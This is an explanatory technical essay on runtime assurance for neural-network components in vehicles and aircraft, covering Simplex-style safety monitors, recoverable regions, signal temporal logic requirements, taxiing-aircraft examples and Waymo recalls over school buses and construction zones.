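# Keeping learned components within required behaviour: envelopes, runtime monitors and countermeasures that act in time

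## Why learned components are bounded from outside

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping a machine safe while it operates. Engineers attach a monitor to a component they could not verify beforehand, and let a simpler mechanism override that component when necessary. They use the technique in cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on a physical process, such as cars, drones and insulin pumps. More and more of these systems contain learned components (also called "learning-enabled components", or LECs), whose behaviour comes from training on data. Nobody can yet fully verify such a component before use, so engineers specify how the whole system must behave, check for departures during operation, and intervene before a departure does harm.

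### The loop, and where learning enters it

Every cyber-physical system runs a loop. Sensors measure the physical world, and perception software uses the measurements to estimate the situation, such as how far ahead an obstacle lies. A planner selects a course of action, and a controller converts it into commands, such as a steering angle or a brake pressure. Actuators carry out the commands, the physical process responds, and the sensors measure the changed world.

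Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write one turn of the loop as an equation:

s′ = s + (F(s) + B·u(h(s, ξ)) + ε)·δ

Here s is the current state, such as position and speed, and s′ is the state one time step δ later. F describes how the system moves without a command, B how a command changes that motion, and ε the disturbances. The sensor h produces an observation, typically a camera image, which depends on the state and on conditions ξ such as lighting and weather. The controller u is the neural network. It receives only this observation, not s itself, and its output changes the state from which the next observation comes. A small error can therefore grow, because as the aircraft drifts, the view becomes less like the training images and the next estimate is worse.

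Learned components can sit at any stage. *Assured Autonomy*, a programme page from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), lists classifiers, control policies acquired by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) and learned models of a system's dynamics. One network can also replace several stages, as in the equation above, where u maps images directly to actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes vehicles and robots that now use large pretrained models, including vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into motion. The paper notes that information and assumptions can be lost at each boundary between stages, so a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly. For example, a perception network that is right on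 99% of images may still cause a vehicle to leave the road if its errors are consecutive.

### What conventional assurance needs and a network lacks

Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, describes how engineers assure ordinary safety-critical software. They begin with requirements and a hazard analysis and refine both into a specification under which, if condition ψ holds at the start and the program runs, it ends in a state where φ holds. Goodloe calls such a specification "actionable", and it is precise enough to define undesired behaviour as well. Engineers then trace each refinement of the design back to a requirement and test the software. For the most critical aviation software, the DO-178C guidelines require tests that invoke every entry and exit point and produce every possible outcome of each decision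 and of each condition within it. Tracing and testing tend to expose code that can't be traced to a requirement.

This process cannot be applied to a trained network. Goodloe's example is a classifier for pictures of birds. Its developers may have many gigabytes of examples, but it is unclear how they would specify a hummingbird. No branch of the program handles hummingbirds, so there is none to trace or cover. Testers can select inputs until every neuron has fired at least once, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful. The problem is worst in perception, where engineers use learning because they do not know how to write the specification.

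Counting failures instead of relying on requirements does not solve the problem, because showing that failures are rare enough takes too much testing. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives civil aviation's figure for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating a rate that low from failure-free flying alone, at 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours, or about 340 years of continuous flying by a thousand aircraft (illustrative arithmetic). The count would arguably have to restart each time the network was retrained. DARPA (2017) made the same point when it launched Assured Autonomy, citing analyses that called for millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. It added that simulation offers very little confidence about rare events with severe consequences.

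The other way is proof. Goodloe judged that formal methods worked very well on small networks but did not scale. The September 2026 results of Akinwande and colleagues are a fair measure of the progress since then. They tested a camera-based emergency-braking benchmark, replacing the camera with a generative model so that a verifier could cover every image the model might produce. A small block of starting states counts as resolved if the verifier either proves it safe or finds a failure in it, so the resolved share can include unsafe states. On the simpler version of the benchmark, the best earlier verifier left 38% of the state space unresolved, and theirs resolves all of it. On the colour version, which had no previously reported result, it resolves over 80%. The guarantee applies to a real vehicle only as far as the generated images match what the real camera would record. This is real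 progress, but it covers a single manoeuvre in a simulated scene, so much still depends on other safeguards.

Goodloe's remarks on runtime checking suggest that this safeguard belongs at the level of the whole system. Software can check during flight that a learned autopilot has stayed inside a geofence, but it cannot check that a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. The specification is missing for the inside of the network, while one often already exists for the system as a whole. For example, the requirement that an aircraft stay on the taxiway is easy to state, even though nobody can say which pixels make a taxiway.

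### Four parts

The usual arrangement has four parts. A high-performing but unverified *primary controller* normally runs the system. A *monitor* checks states, inputs or outputs and reports departures from required behaviour. A *decision module* uses those reports to determine when to switch to a simpler, verified *backup controller* and when to switch back. Many descriptions treat the monitor and the decision module as one part. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) does this, and notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system.

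Hobbs and colleagues express the mechanism as a function that takes the present state x and the primary controller's command, u_des, and returns the command that the actuators receive, u_act. The function must put safety first and, subject to that, keep u_act as close to u_des as possible, which usually means passing u_des through unchanged. Some designs replace the command and others only correct it.

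The function is attractive because it includes no description of how the primary controller works. Verifying the guard therefore gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. The primary controller may even be a person, whose behaviour nobody has to verify. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

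This independence is easy to overstate. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, argues that nobody had precisely stated the conditions for it and that a widely used certification pattern violates them. Hobbs and colleagues do not claim that the guard removes the need for some confidence in the primary controller. The assurance case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, addresses how far an assessor may trust the guard or the controller.

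### From factory upgrades to neural networks

The arrangement predates its use with learned components. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to help factories that were afraid to update their software. In one of their anecdotes, a plant never adopted a proven process improvement because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem, because the vote cancels an improvement made to a minority of the copies and accepts a bug introduced into the majority. Their Simplex architecture runs new software alongside a trusted safety controller. They demonstrated it on a computer balancing an inverted pendulum, invited the audience to insert any bugs into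 the control software, and reported that the control could only get better.

The idea's lasting slogan, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", is the title of a 2001 article by Lui Sha. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with sorting. In his example, a slow sorting program has been proved correct and a fast one has not. The system runs the fast program under a timer and allows it only to rearrange items, never to add, delete or alter them. It then checks that the list is in order, which takes a single pass. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the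 list, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

A finished list is easy to check, but often no test can tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's method therefore depends on checking whether the simple controller can still handle the state that follows the command. If it can, the system allows the command without knowing whether it is correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which flies on sophisticated control software written for it and carries a second controller that uses the control laws of the older 747, which have over 25 years of use. The new software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the old laws can stabilise.

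DARPA's programme applied this thinking to learned components from 2017. Its goal, which it called continual assurance, was a provisional safety argument made at design time that engineers keep monitoring and updating as the system and its surroundings change. By 2026 Simplex is a standard reference point. Zheng and colleagues use it as the runtime layer in their proposed scheme for systems that contain foundation models. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) moves the pairing of complex and simple parts from control into perception. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to high-level commands, checking whether a command still leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

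### Three nested sets

Sha's test, whether the simple controller can still handle the next state, depends on a distinction that is easy to show on a chart. For a car driving straight at a wall, one axis is the distance to the wall and the other is the car's speed. Each point on the chart is a state.

The whole chart is the first set, which contains every physically possible state, including those in which the car has gone through the wall. The second set lies inside the first and contains the states within the required envelope, which here are those in which the car has not hit the wall. The third set, the *recoverable region*, lies inside the second and contains the states from which a given countermeasure, such as full braking, can still keep the car inside the envelope.

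Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car is still inside the envelope because it has not hit anything. If its brakes can slow it at a = 8 m/s² (an illustrative figure), it needs v²/2a, or about 125 metres, to stop, so a crash is already certain. All such states form a band between the second set and the third. If a monitor raises the alarm only at the edge of the envelope, the car will already have crossed the whole band. The decision module therefore has to act at the edge of the recoverable region, with some margin for delay.

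The recoverable region depends on the countermeasure as much as on the car. It grows with better brakes, shrinks on a wet road, and has a different shape if the car swerves instead of braking. Engineers can compute the region in several ways, and the result determines how much freedom the primary controller can have.

### Two examples

The first example is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a taxiway. Boeing supplied the original system, TaxiNet, to researchers in the DARPA programme. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a forward-facing camera on the right wing, a network that estimates the aircraft's position from each image, and a handwritten controller that turns the estimate into steering, so only perception is learned. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous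 Systems* (2023), the network has 24 layers and outputs the cross-track error, which is the distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error in degrees. Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. At an illustrative 5 metres per second, an aircraft that starts on the centreline with an uncorrected heading error of 5 degrees crosses that limit in about three and a half seconds.

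Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) adds a second aim, in tension with the first, of avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway. A guard that halted the aircraft at every doubtful image would satisfy Boeing's limit but be useless. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that in trials on a small test aircraft, the safeguards routed the aircraft around an obstacle and stopped it when something obscured the camera. It gives no failure rates, and the programme's manager said important work remained before real-world deployment.

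The second example is a road vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, modelled on the emergency-braking benchmark. A network maps camera images to a braking command, the envelope excludes any contact, and the backup controller applies the brakes in full. At 20 metres per second, with the same braking of 8 metres per second squared (again, illustrative figures), the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop. If braking begins with 20 metres left, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second, although it was inside the envelope when the brakes came on.

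Engineers first write the required envelope in a form that software can check, then derive from it what the learned component must deliver. Next, they choose a countermeasure and compute its recoverable region. They then build monitors for the system's state and for the learned component's inputs and outputs, and check that detection and response together fit within the time available. The assurance case comes last because it draws on all the earlier steps.

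## Writing the required behaviour so that it can be checked

A pilot understands "stay on the taxiway", but software cannot check that instruction until engineers decide which quantity to measure, how large it may become, for how long, and in what circumstances the limit applies. Writing the required envelope means making those decisions for every hazard and recording them unambiguously.

### From hazards to limits

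Engineers first list the hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm. They have two standard methods for finding them. In a fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they start from each way a part can fail and work forward to the effects. For each hazard, they then choose a physical quantity that shows how close the system is to it and set a limit on that quantity. They also specify how long the quantity may stay outside the limit, since a short excursion may be harmless when a longer one is not, and the operating conditions in which the limit applies.

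For the taxiing aircraft, part of the result might look like this (all figures are illustrative):

| Hazard | Quantity | Limit | Time | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the pavement | Distance from the centreline | At most 2 m | Always | Approved taxiways, daylight |
| Aircraft drifts towards the edge | Distance from the centreline | 1 m | Back below the limit within 2 s | Approved taxiways, daylight |
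| Aircraft strikes an object | Gap to the nearest object | At least 3 m | Always | Approved taxiways, daylight |
| Camera gives no usable image | Image brightness | Between two calibrated values | Outside them for at most 1 s | Whenever the network is steering |
| Aircraft blocks the taxiway | Time since it set off | 180 s to reach the end | Once per run | No order to hold |

These limits specify what must stay true but not when a countermeasure must begin. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published rule for the minimum safe gap between a car and the one ahead, specifies both.

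*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) gives a much longer list of requirements for an aircraft that follows a runway centreline by camera, as TaxiNet does. The requirements cover the whole system's safety and performance, the network's performance, the environment, and failures such as dirt on the lens. The safety requirements come from a risk analysis, the performance and environmental ones from the system's design requirements, and the failure ones from the two methods described above. Most requirements can go unmet briefly, because otherwise the monitor would raise too many false alarms.

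Engineers have to choose the limit and the time together. One of He and Schumann's requirements forbids an aircraft already near the right edge from pointing further right for more than 10 seconds. For example, an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second with a heading error of 5 degrees drifts 4.4 metres in that time. A wide runway may have room for this drift, but it would exceed a 2-metre limit on a taxiway.

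The hazard also determines the size of the limit. Boeing's limit for TaxiNet was 1.5 metres from the centreline. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) treats 8 metres as the point at which an aircraft leaves the taxiway, so an aircraft 3 metres off the centreline would exceed Boeing's limit but still be on the pavement. In their runway simulations, He and Schumann use 40 feet (about 12 metres).

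Some limits and deadlines can come from data. *Parametric* versions of the notation described below leave these values blank, and *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses one to find values that fit a system. He and Schumann took most of their thresholds and time intervals from a statistical analysis of simulated runs. This is reasonable for questions such as how much the network's output normally jumps between images, but it is a poor way to set a safety limit, because a limit fitted to the system's behaviour cannot show that the behaviour is acceptable. The position of the pavement's edge, for example, has to come from a survey of the airport.

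### Signal temporal logic

English is too imprecise for the time column of the table. "The aircraft shall return to the centreline within 2 seconds" does not specify when the 2 seconds begin or whether the aircraft must stay there afterwards. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) removes such ambiguities, and *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) describes it as a widely adopted language for requirements on cyber-physical systems.

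A *signal* is a quantity that varies over time, and a *trace* is the record of one run. The simplest formula compares a signal with a number. If e is the cross-track error in metres, then |e| ≤ 2 is true at some moments and may be false at others. The ordinary connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →) join such comparisons, and three operators add time:

- *Always*, written G[a,b] for "globally", is true now if the formula after it holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now.
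- *Eventually*, written F[a,b] for "finally", is true now if the formula after it holds at one or more moments in that window.
- *Until*, written U, joins two formulas and requires the first to hold until the second becomes true.

Without a window, "always" covers the whole run. The first two rows of the table then become:

φ₁ = G(|e| ≤ 2)

φ₂ = G(|e| > 1 → F[0,2](|e| < 1))

φ₁ requires the error to stay within 2 metres at all times. φ₂ requires that whenever the error exceeds 1 metre, it drops below 1 metre within 2 seconds, but it doesn't have to stay there. An aircraft that swings out to 1.9 metres and back every two seconds therefore satisfies both formulas. To exclude such weaving, engineers have to write a third formula, like the requirement against oscillation that He and Schumann wrote for their aircraft.

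### The margin

STL gives each trace both a yes-or-no verdict on whether it satisfies a formula and a number called its *robustness*. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) defines robustness as approximately the signed distance by which a signal can change before the verdict changes. The robustness of f ≥ c is f − c, so the robustness of |e| ≤ 2 is 2 − |e|. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two robustness values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

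Suppose the aircraft records its error once a second and the trace is 0.4, 1.3, 1.6, 0.8 metres. The margins for φ₁ are 1.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 1.2 metres. The smallest is 0.4, so the trace satisfies φ₁ with 0.4 metres to spare.

For φ₂, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so the margin at each moment is the largest value of 1 − |e| from then until 2 seconds later. At the first reading, the margin is 0.6. At the second, the values in the window are −0.3, −0.6 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.2. The windows of the last two readings both contain the 0.8-metre reading, so their margins cannot be lower than 0.2 whatever the aircraft does next. The trace therefore satisfies φ₂ by 0.2 metres.

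That figure doesn't show how close the aircraft came to missing the deadline. It went past 1 metre at the second reading and was back inside at the fourth, exactly 2 seconds later. If it had needed one more second (0.4, 1.3, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8), the margin of φ₂ would have been −0.2 and the trace would have violated φ₂, while the margin of φ₁ would still have been 0.4. A second measure, *time robustness*, is how far a trajectory can shift in time without changing the verdict, as *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) explains.

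*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that a positive robustness value guarantees that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value guarantees that it does not. There is no guarantee when the value is exactly zero.

Readings taken once a second also miss what happens between them. To judge the whole motion, engineers need a bound on how fast the error can change. If the aircraft never moves sideways faster than 1.1 metres per second, it can have strayed at most (1.3 + 1.6 + 1.1)/2, or 2.0 metres, between the readings of 1.3 and 1.6 metres, so φ₁ holds throughout. An aircraft travelling at 5 metres per second reaches that sideways speed when its heading is off by about 13 degrees. If the heading error can be larger, the four readings are not enough to show whether φ₁ held throughout.

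Finally, the margin calculation does not account for units. If the position requirement has 0.4 metres to spare on a limit of 2 metres, and the heading requirement has 5 degrees to spare on a limit of 35, "and" takes the smaller number, 0.4, and position looks like the tighter constraint. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 20% for position and 14% for heading, so heading is the tighter one.

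### Checking the translation

Few engineers write temporal logic fluently, and a precise formula can still be wrong. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write requirements in a restricted form of English, which it converts into logic. But one of the examples that Agogino and colleagues give for the tool appears to contain a mistake. The original English requirement is that the aircraft should very rarely turn more than 35 degrees away from the centreline. The restricted version requires the probability that the aircraft ever has a heading error of 35 degrees *or less* to be at most 0.002. Read literally, this requires the aircraft to stay more than 35 degrees off the centreline the whole time, with a probability of at least 0.998.

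In a second example, the English requirement applies to an aircraft near the right border, but the restricted version applies whenever the heading exceeds a limit and does not mention position.

Running the formula on a trace with an obvious verdict, such as an aircraft rolling straight along the line, would reveal both mistakes within seconds. FRET includes a simulator for this purpose. Each formula needs at least one test trace that it should accept and one that it should reject, though people tend to forget the second.

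### Avoiding harm and doing the job

A parked aircraft satisfies φ₁ and φ₂ for ever, just as a parked car satisfies "never touch an obstacle". If the envelope contained only requirements of this kind, the best countermeasure would be to keep the vehicle parked.

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) distinguishes doing the intended job from avoiding harm, using three conditions taken from an existing proposal for certifying products: the system does what it is supposed to do in foreseeable operating conditions, someone has properly captured what it is supposed to do, and it causes no unacceptable harm. The paper's own condition for an emergency brake covers only harm. If S is the set of safe states, then braking that begins in S must lead to a state in S. This doesn't require the car to go anywhere, so a car that always stayed parked would meet it but fail the first of the three conditions.

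The envelope therefore also needs service requirements. The simplest is an "eventually" with a deadline, such as F[0,180](aircraft at the end of the taxiway), which the parked aircraft fails after three minutes. The requirements listed by He and Schumann include a minimum speed along the runway and arrival within a reasonable time. Their list also shows how easily such a requirement can leave a loophole. Nearly all of their requirements apply only while the tracking system is active, and the one about arrival treats the moment the system stops being active as arrival at the end of the runway. If the requirements are read literally, a system that switched itself off after five seconds would meet all of them.

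An availability requirement closes that gap, but engineers can't check it from a single trace. If at least 98 of 100 runs must finish without an unnecessary stop, for example, they have to count stops over many runs and judge afterwards which were unnecessary. They also have to decide which requirement to relax when requirements conflict. They usually put avoiding harm first and suspend the service deadline while a countermeasure is acting, but still count the stop against availability.

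This separation works for ground vehicles because standing still is usually harmless. It does not work for an aircraft in flight, which cannot stop, or for an insulin pump. A pump that delivers nothing will never cause an overdose, but it will injure its wearer through lack of insulin. For systems like these, part of the service is itself a safety requirement and needs its own limit and deadline.

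### When the requirement is a rule

Some duties don't depend on how close the vehicle is to anything. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until it has finished loading. A car that stops and then creeps past the bus during loading breaks the law, even if the road beside the bus is empty.

In STL, the second half of the duty is that whenever the car has stopped for a bus whose signals are on, its speed stays at or below 0.1 metres per second *until* the signals are off. The ordinary "until" also requires the signals to go off at some point, which depends on the bus driver, so engineers use a weaker version that can still be satisfied if the signals stay on. The limit is 0.1 rather than zero because a stationary car would meet a limit of zero with a margin of exactly zero, the one value at which robustness doesn't show whether the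 requirement is met.

In 2025, the driving system of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, ranked this duty too low. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October after a Waymo car in Georgia passed a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked how well the cars followed school-bus laws and how Waymo had designed the system to comply with them. Waymo gave the cause in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

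Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, the software sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this problem before the prediction method changed. Waymo knew of 12 citations, between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It updated every car between 5 and 17 November so that keeping out of the way no longer took priority over remaining stopped.

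A guard that checked only distance would have missed all of this, since every collision margin could have stayed well above zero. According to Waymo's filing, the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional while the cars drove past.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations by January and said that they had continued after the recall. One of the later cases had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped on 12 January for a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active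 signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The software may have ranked the car's duties correctly by then, but the input that the duty to stay stopped depended on was false.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA said it had opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it, so the number of citations is a lower bound on the number of violations.

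The case also shows a weakness of "always". Under the formula, one violation counts as failure, yet no learned system will achieve zero violations. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At two thousand a week, the 12 citations would come to fewer than one per thousand encounters. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Engineers should write the rule as "always" for the monitor, and separately agree with the regulator on the violation rate at which they would have to withdraw the system.

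### Stating the operating conditions

Every limit applies only in some circumstances. Agogino and colleagues define the operational design domain as the part of a system's intended environment, including all foreseeable operating conditions, for which engineers design it and in which they expect it to do its job. In the logic, the requirement is an implication: if the conditions hold, then the limits hold. Outside the conditions, this formula is true whatever the system does, so the envelope needs a companion requirement, for example that whenever the conditions cease to hold, the vehicle is stationary in a safe place within 30 seconds (an illustrative figure).

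ISO 34503, the 2023 international standard for describing such domains on the road, sets out a hierarchy of conditions divided into scenery, such as road types and junctions; environment, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires the manufacturer to describe the domain. It also requires the vehicle to recognise when it has left the domain, which is the more important requirement for a runtime guard. In aviation, the European regulator's 2021 guidance on machine learning, which He and Schumann follow, requires developers to record the operating parameters that determined their choice of training, validation and test data.

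He and Schumann's system shows why. Its developers had trained the network only on images taken at 9 a.m. In simulation, it did well until about 2 p.m., when its success rate began to fall. By mid-afternoon the aircraft's shadow lay across the runway and the system effectively stopped working. The developers then added an operating condition that the system may run only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.

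A time limit is a good condition for a monitor because a clock is easy to read. But time is only a proxy for the position of the shadow, which also depends on the season, the latitude and the direction of the runway, so a window measured in June may be wrong in December. Even in the original simulations, the limit allows half an hour of operation after performance begins to decline.

Waymo made a similar substitution in 2026. On 20 April one of its cars detected flood water that might be impassable, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and slowed but did not stop. The same day Waymo excluded times and places with a high flood risk, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists these exclusions as an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles while Waymo worked on a final one. Checking a forecast before a trip starts is easier for a dispatcher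 than judging the depth of water on a dark road is from a moving car.

School districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked for the same kind of restriction, with no Waymo service at pick-up and drop-off times. School hours are easy to check. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. Given what followed, the restriction would have been safer until somebody had shown that the fixes worked, though it would have stopped service at two busy times of day.

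### How this step goes wrong

A missing hazard is the hardest fault to find, because nothing in the system reports it. It shows up when an accident, near miss or citation occurs while every monitored margin is positive. The long and careful list by He and Schumann has no requirement that mentions an object on the runway, so an aircraft could satisfy the whole list until it hit a truck parked on the centreline. Another part of the aircraft may well handle such objects, but an assessor should ask which part. The assessor should also search incident records from similar systems for events that the envelope would have allowed.

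Other envelopes address the right hazard but limit a quantity that the system cannot measure. The error in φ₁ is the aircraft's true distance from the centreline, but the monitor receives only an estimate, which may come from the network it is supposed to check. If the aircraft is 3 metres off the line and the network reports 0.4, the monitor computes a positive margin of 1.6 metres. He and Schumann acknowledge that their signals contain no ground truth. They add satellite navigation as a second source, but do not treat that as verified either. Engineers can find the fault in trials by comparing the monitor's margins with those computed from surveyed positions. If the two never differ by more than 0.3 metres (an illustrative figure), engineers can tighten the monitored limit from 2 to 1.7 metres. The trace computed earlier then has a margin of 0.1 metres instead of 0.4. The network's required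 accuracy belongs in the component's own requirements.

Conflicts between requirements can be hard to see. "Reach the end within 180 seconds" and "do not move while something blocks the camera" are compatible when the camera's view is clear. They conflict only if something blocks the camera for three minutes, which depends on the environment. FRET can find such conflicts by checking whether the system can satisfy every requirement *whatever* the environment does within the stated conditions, a property called realizability. If the system can't, FRET returns the smallest sets of requirements that conflict and an example trace in which they do. Agogino and colleagues note that the check is computationally hard and, as of 2024, did not cover requirements containing probabilities. The check is meant to find pairs like Waymo's two duties, to remain stopped for a bus and to keep out of its way,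 but it can do so only if somebody has written both of them down. If a conflict goes undetected, the vehicle in operation breaks one rule while correctly obeying another, or hesitates between the two.

The last fault is an operating condition that the system cannot recognise. Excluding active construction zones from the permitted operating conditions achieves little if the car cannot tell that it is in one. The car then drives normally, at normal speed, in a place where it should not be. In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, and on 18 May seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, gives two causes: the cars failed to recognise the zones, or they prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards.

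Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had updated the software. Part of the remedy improves recognition of construction zones. Because recognition will still sometimes fail, the cars now also slow down when they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone, and Waymo uses advance information about planned closures to keep them out.

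## Deriving what the learned component must deliver

The required envelope limits the whole system, but the people who train a network need a requirement on the network itself. Telling them that an aircraft must stay within 2 metres of the centreline is little use, because its position also depends on the controller, the steering and the speed. Engineers have to work back from that limit to the errors they can allow the network to make.

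In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) derive a network's accuracy requirement from the aim of keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. They first refine that aim into a bound on the sideways offset, then derive the required accuracy from that bound, treating the network as a sensor. They call any difference between the network's output and the correct value an *error*, which may become a *failure* if it exceeds a specified bound, and choosing this bound is the hard part.

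### Contracts between components

An *assume-guarantee contract* consists of an assumption A about a component's inputs and surroundings and a guarantee G about its output. The component meets the contract if G holds whenever A does. When A is false, the contract requires nothing of the component, so some other part of the system has to cover that case.

For the taxiing aircraft, the contracts might be (all figures are illustrative):

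| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Approved taxiway, daylight, aircraft within 2 m of the centreline | An estimate of position and heading every 0.2 s, with errors inside a stated bound |
| Controller | Estimates that arrive on time and inside that bound | Commands that steer the estimated position and heading back to the line |
| Steering | Dry surface, speed of 5 m/s | A turn of 10 degrees per second on command |

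To show that these contracts are enough to meet the system's limit, engineers first check that the operating conditions or another part's guarantee satisfies each assumption. They then check that the guarantees together ensure the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the line.

The network's assumption that the aircraft is near the line depends on the network having worked correctly so far. The argument avoids circularity by going one time step at a time. The aircraft starts on the line, so the assumption is true for the first image. The guarantees then keep the aircraft within 2 metres of the line until the next image, so the assumption is true again. The argument does not cover an aircraft that starts 3 metres off the line.

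### How much error the aircraft can tolerate

The bound on the heading error follows from the aircraft's speed, its turn rate and the room it has on the taxiway. Suppose the aircraft normally stays within 0.5 metres of the line, which leaves a margin m of 1.5 metres inside the 2-metre limit. It moves at a speed v of 5 metres per second and can turn at a rate ω of 10 degrees per second.

Now suppose the network misreports the heading by a constant angle c for T seconds, and its position estimate fails to show the resulting drift. The controller steers until the *estimated* heading is zero, which leaves the aircraft pointing c away from the line. When the error ends, the aircraft straightens up. If the error lasts long enough for the aircraft to complete the turn, the drift is approximately

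d = v·c·T

with c in radians. The steering rate drops out because a slow turn delays the drift at the start and prolongs it by the same amount at the end. If the error ends before the aircraft completes the turn, the drift is smaller:

d = v·ω·T²

with ω in radians per second. Setting d equal to the margin in the first formula gives c·T = 1.5/5 = 0.3 radian-seconds, or about 17 degree-seconds. The aircraft can therefore tolerate an error of 3 degrees for 5.7 seconds, or 10 degrees for 1.7 seconds.

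A good controller loosens this bound. If the position estimate stays correct, the controller detects the drift and steers back. For example, if it aims 3 degrees towards the line for every metre of offset, an aircraft with a constant heading error of 3 degrees drifts 1 metre off the line and stays there. In simulation, Agogino and colleagues compared two networks for following a centreline. One had a small bias on one side of the line, and the other had substantial errors far out on the other side. Both performed satisfactorily in the complete system because the controller was robust.

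### Why average accuracy is the wrong requirement

An average leaves out T, how long an error lasts. For example, two hypothetical networks each produce five estimates a second for the aircraft above. Network A misreads every tenth image by 30 degrees, alternating between left and right, and reads the others perfectly. Network B misreads every image by 3 degrees to the left. Both have an average absolute error of 3 degrees.

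Each of A's mistakes lasts 0.2 seconds, during which the aircraft turns only 2 degrees and moves about 3.5 centimetres sideways before the next mistake moves it back. B uses up the 1.5-metre margin in under six seconds. Yet if a test counts any estimate within 5 degrees as correct, A scores 90% and B scores 100%.

Asaadi and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy by the probability density of the sensor's error. This is more informative than an average because it shows how often each size of error occurs, but neither measure shows the order in which errors occur.

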